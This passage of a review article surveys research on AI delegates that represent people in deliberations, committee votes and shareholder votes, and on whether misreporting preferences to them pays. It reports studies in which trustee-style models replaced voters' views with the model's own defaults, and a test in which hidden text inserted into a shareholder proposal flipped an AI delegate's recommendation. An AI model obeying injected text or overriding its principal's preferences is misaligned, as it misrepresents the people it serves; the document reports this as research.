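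The 746 participants each tried three procedures, in random order and on different topics. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own, taking four mock interviews into account. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated the procedures 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on average, respectively.

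According to the study's headline figures, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each procedure. The study also measured satisfaction in two other ways, and dividing the reported effects for those measures gives lower percentages.

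| Measure | Share of the gap that agents closed |
|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each procedure | 68% |
| Comparison of all three procedures at the end | 58% |
| Ratings during the procedure | 40% |

Also, the discussion used for comparison was among one person and four machines. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans. They generally agreed that their agent represented them accurately, though one wrote that the agent "was steamrolled".

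These measures show how people felt about being represented, but not whether the agents got them the budgets they wanted. What people wanted is also hard to define, because their preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. An agent that faithfully defended its principal's original budget would often have been defending one she no longer preferred by the end.

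### How an instruction can buy influence

Anthis and colleagues measured influence in a separate experiment, with 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. Each of the five agents in a discussion received random instructions about how to argue. An additional AI, the Policy Writer, drafted the group's budget and revised it as they spoke. The experimenters then compared the final budget with the one each simulated person had wanted beforehand. Their measure of similarity is

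$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |b_k - g_k|,$$

where $b_k$ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority $k$ and $g_k$ is what the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each would score 80.

Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating the desired percentages and speaking later in each round also increased influence. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less.

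A second experiment, in which all the agents ran on Gemini models, found the same pattern and gives the size of each effect.

| Change in the agent's situation | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest instead of highest cooperativeness | 3.1 |
| States the desired percentages | 2.5 |
| States exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaks last instead of first | 1.8 |

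Final budgets were 6.2 points closer to what a simulated person wanted when that person had an agent in the group than when they did not. The effect of instructing an agent to write at length was therefore more than half as large as the effect of having an agent.

This gives principals a reason to instruct their agents strategically. Suppose a resident wants a particular budget and would prefer an agent that is brief and polite. If she asks for one, the group will probably end up further from her budget than if she asks for a long-winded and stubborn one. She doesn't have to misstate any preference about the budget, but her instructions about tone are also part of her strategy in Gibbard's sense. Because her best instructions differ from her sincere ones, she has the same kind of incentive as a voter who could gain by burying a rival on a Borda ballot.

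If everyone responds to the incentive, much of the advantage should disappear, because the budget is fixed and people who disagree can't all shift it towards their own preferences. The five agents would still be long-winded and stubborn. The experiment varied each agent's instructions independently, so its estimates describe how much one principal gains when the others haven't all given the same instructions.

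The result for exaggeration, which is closer to a misreport in the usual sense, is more reassuring. Agents told to exaggerate their principal's numbers relative to the current draft did better than agents that gave no numbers, but worse than agents that gave accurate ones. In the Gemini experiment, the difference between exaggerating and accurate agents was small enough to be due to chance.

If the Policy Writer had averaged the five budgets, exaggerating should have helped a lot. A person who wants 40% for a priority when the other four want 20% would get 24% by being honest and 36% by demanding 100%. The Policy Writer may discount extreme demands, or the agents may have exaggerated clumsily. The experiment tested only one way of exaggerating, and a principal who could try several might find a better one.

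Organisers could remove some of these incentives by giving every agent the same word limit and rotating the speaking order. They could also ask every principal for percentages, so that people who already know to give them would have no advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets, but haven't tested this. The 746 human participants didn't choose how their agents argued, so nobody knows how many people would use these tactics. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

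### Habermolt, a public platform

Low and colleagues made AI delegates available to the public on the website Habermolt, which had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents by May 2026. Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. It can then join deliberations by itself, at intervals the user sets, if it judges that its memory contains enough about the user's views. In each deliberation, it writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks all the proposed statements.

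The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and resolves cycles by comparing the strongest chains of majorities. When someone adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of every earlier ranking until the agents review their rankings, so ballots temporarily contain a judgement that neither the user nor the agent has made.

Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents by editing any opinion, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion.

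A user's correction applies only to future deliberations. If an agent has misunderstood its user's view on taxes and joined twelve deliberations about taxes, the user has to find and fix each one. The site also doesn't record whether an edit corrects the agent's mistake or reflects a change in the user's view.

Having agents both write and rank statements turned out to be less of a problem than expected, although it could lead them to write to win instead of to represent their users. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations and asked two language models to judge how well each resulting statement represented each user. Both judges ranked the site's method first. Its statements did less well on specificity, and Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific. However, the judges disagreed widely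 about specificity. A single AI told to be specific beat a plain summary in 26% of comparisons according to one judge and in 87% according to the other.

None of this tests whether a user could gain by having her agent rank the statements dishonestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that someone sometimes can, because many statements can win and no user is a dictator. Habermolt shows how agents have ranked each statement and lets users change their rankings afterwards, which gives a manipulator much of what she needs. Yet no agent had submitted a second ranking in any deliberation. Users may be honest, or they may not care enough to manipulate, since most weren't checking what their agents wrote and the result is only a statement on a website.

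### Ballots for people who don't vote

Many people don't vote, and a delegate's prediction could be better than a blank ballot. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that decide repeatedly, such as committees. In each round, members who are present approve as many options as they like. A delegate learns from a member's earlier ballots and votes only when that member is absent.

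Absences made the results less fair. Groups of like-minded members got their way less often than their size warranted, and individuals had longer runs of decisions they hadn't approved. When delegates stood in for the absent members, these measures were usually not significantly different from their levels at full turnout.

The study's voting rules also give members a reason to misreport, though the study wasn't designed to examine it. One rule, Perpetual Consensus, gives more weight to members who have lost before. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 in each round, and the supporters of the winning option split a loss of weight equal to the number of members. If four of five members support the winning option, each of the four loses 1.25.

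| | Weight of a supporter who approves it | Weight of a supporter who leaves it off her ballot |
|---|---|---|
| All four approve it | 0.75 | – |
| Three approve it, one doesn't | 0.33 | 2 |

The option wins whether or not the member votes for it. If she leaves it off her ballot, she still gets a result she likes, and she enters the next round with six times the weight of the others who like it. A delegate that learned from her strategic ballots would wrongly conclude that she dislikes such options, and would vote accordingly in her absence.

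*Generative AI voting* (2026) examined AI ballots using more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 real elections. The AI's choices were fairly consistent with people's in simple majority elections, but much less so on complex ballots. This is some evidence against the hope that delegates will make long rankings practical.

How much such errors matter depends on the voting rule. The method of equal shares, which cities can use to choose local projects, held up well. It gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, and a project goes ahead only if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. Results under this rule were fairer and more representative when an AI filled in some ballots, especially for people likely to abstain. But a voter can still gain by misreporting her preferences. She can leave a popular project off her ballot, let others pay for it, and save her part of the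 budget for something else.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what the voters want, or a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

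A loyal delegate misreports its principal's ranking only to get her a result she ranks higher, whereas a trustee can replace her ranking with a different one.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models take each role. They generated 100 profiles of American voters and had four models, including GPT-4o, vote for them on policy proposals. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, in one version for each of six five-year periods. With $u_t$ as the estimate for period $t$, the total for each answer was

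$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t,$$

and the trustee picked the answer with the higher total. The number $\alpha$ says how much the future counts. Suppose yes is worth 30 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while no is always worth 50. With $\alpha = 1$, yes wins by 330 to 300. With $\alpha = 0.2$, no wins by about 62 to 45.

Where experts largely agree, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards the experts' view. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions, the trustees moved towards each model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. The table gives the share of votes on these questions that matched the default.

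| Voters or model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Profiles with incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles with incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

These errors mostly go in one direction, so they don't cancel out in a large electorate. With one of the models, Claude Haiku, support for more immigration rose from 46% to 92%, which would turn a narrow defeat into a landslide win without anyone misreporting anything.

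The agreement with experts is weak evidence that the trustees reason well about people's interests, because on every one of those questions the experts' position was also the model's default. Trustees that voted as the model would anyway would have agreed with the experts too. The voters were also fictional, so they couldn't judge whether a trustee had served them well, and the models are now old.

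A trustee also changes what a user has reason to tell it. A Republican who learns that her agent tends to overrule her has a reason to overstate her views until it votes as she wants, while a user whose agent copies her vote on a yes-or-no question has no reason to misstate it.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, but many of them don't vote. At Goldman Sachs in 2025, roughly a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses for two executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). People who invest through funds usually have no vote, because the fund manager votes for them.

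*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each fund investor an AI that learns her views and predicts how she would vote. Some fund managers already let investors choose from a few ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors did so in a trial by the fund company Vanguard. The fund would weight each prediction by the size of the investor's holding, then either vote all its shares with the majority or split them. The paper presents a design and a research agenda but no experiment.

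Shareholder voting is an unusually favourable case for strategy-proofness because most items offer only two options, for and against, and a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof even if some people have more votes than others. However, if the AI is 60% confident that an investor favours a proposal, the design allows the fund to count her as either a whole vote in favour or 0.6 of a vote. If the fund counts fractions, anyone who mildly favours a proposal gains by sounding certain about it. Rounding each prediction to a yes or a no removes most of this incentive, though someone whose AI might misjudge her still has a reason to speak emphatically.

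However, a strategy-proof vote doesn't protect against manipulation by the people who write the proposals. The political scientist Andy Hall built a delegate for himself with Claude Opus 4.5, as he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He discussed his views on corporate governance with it, then gave it a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. When he added text that human readers couldn't see, claiming that large investors supported the proposal, the delegate recommended voting yes.

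Hall also instructed a second model to follow the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise investors how to vote. The model agreed with ISS's recommendations on over 90% of 35 real proposals, though small changes to his instructions noticeably shifted the rate. This model was harder to mislead, but he changed its recommendation on a proposal to Disney by adding a visible section that called the topic a priority for institutional investors.

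Hall tried only a handful of attacks by himself, so his test can't establish how often they work, and he notes that models often spot hidden text. But the test does expose a gap in what strategy-proofness covers. The theorems assume that voters know the options, and address only whether a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. Here every ballot could be sincere, given what the delegate believes about the proposal. A proposal's author who finds wording that sways one popular model could sway the ballots of everyone who uses that model.

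The largest known deployment is at JPMorgan. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the bank's asset management arm replaced the two dominant proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. According to *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the bank planned to use the platform in the United States starting with that year's season of annual meetings.

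Accounts differ on how much the AI decides. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that the bank would rely on AI tools to research companies and make voting decisions. The trade publication Private Banker International, citing an internal memo seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Proxy IQ produces recommendations for portfolio managers and that the bank would also rely on its own stewardship team. The Daily Upside quotes the memo as describing a tool that collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings. The reports based on the memo are better evidence, and they suggest that people make the final decision with an AI's advice.

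Proxy IQ is also a different kind of delegate from those in the studies. The memo mentions data about companies but not asking the bank's clients what they want. The bank is in effect the principal, and its clients have nothing to misreport.

### Which delegates vote, and who tested lying

The table gives each system's status and what its evidence covers. A result is "binding" here if the delegate's report directly settled something for real people.

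| Study or system | Whose views | Binding result? | Tested whether misreporting pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Should I State or Should I Show?* | 267 people | Only their own bonuses | No |
| Anthis and colleagues, human study | 746 people | No | No |
| Anthis and colleagues, influence study | Simulated people | No | Partly |
| Low and colleagues | Users of a public website | No | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Absent committee members | No | No |
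| *Generative AI voting* | Simulated voters | No | No |
| Fulay and colleagues, on trustees | Fictional voters | No | No |
| Free Systems | Andy Hall | No | No, but he altered proposals |
| Proxy IQ | JPMorgan | Advises on real votes | Nothing for clients to report |

Proxy IQ is the only system in the table that is involved in official votes, apparently as an adviser. Hall mentions that the blockchain company NEAR is building delegates for DAOs, online organisations whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) treats the use of AI to cast people's ballots in public elections as speculation about the future.

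The last column is nearly empty because most of these researchers studied whether delegates represent people accurately or leave them satisfied. The influence study comes closest to testing incentives, but the experimenters assigned the exaggeration, and the principals were simulated. Among the studies with real people, only the lottery experiment paid participants according to what their delegates did. Each participant's bonus depended only on her own delegate and on chance, so lying to the delegate could only have hurt her.
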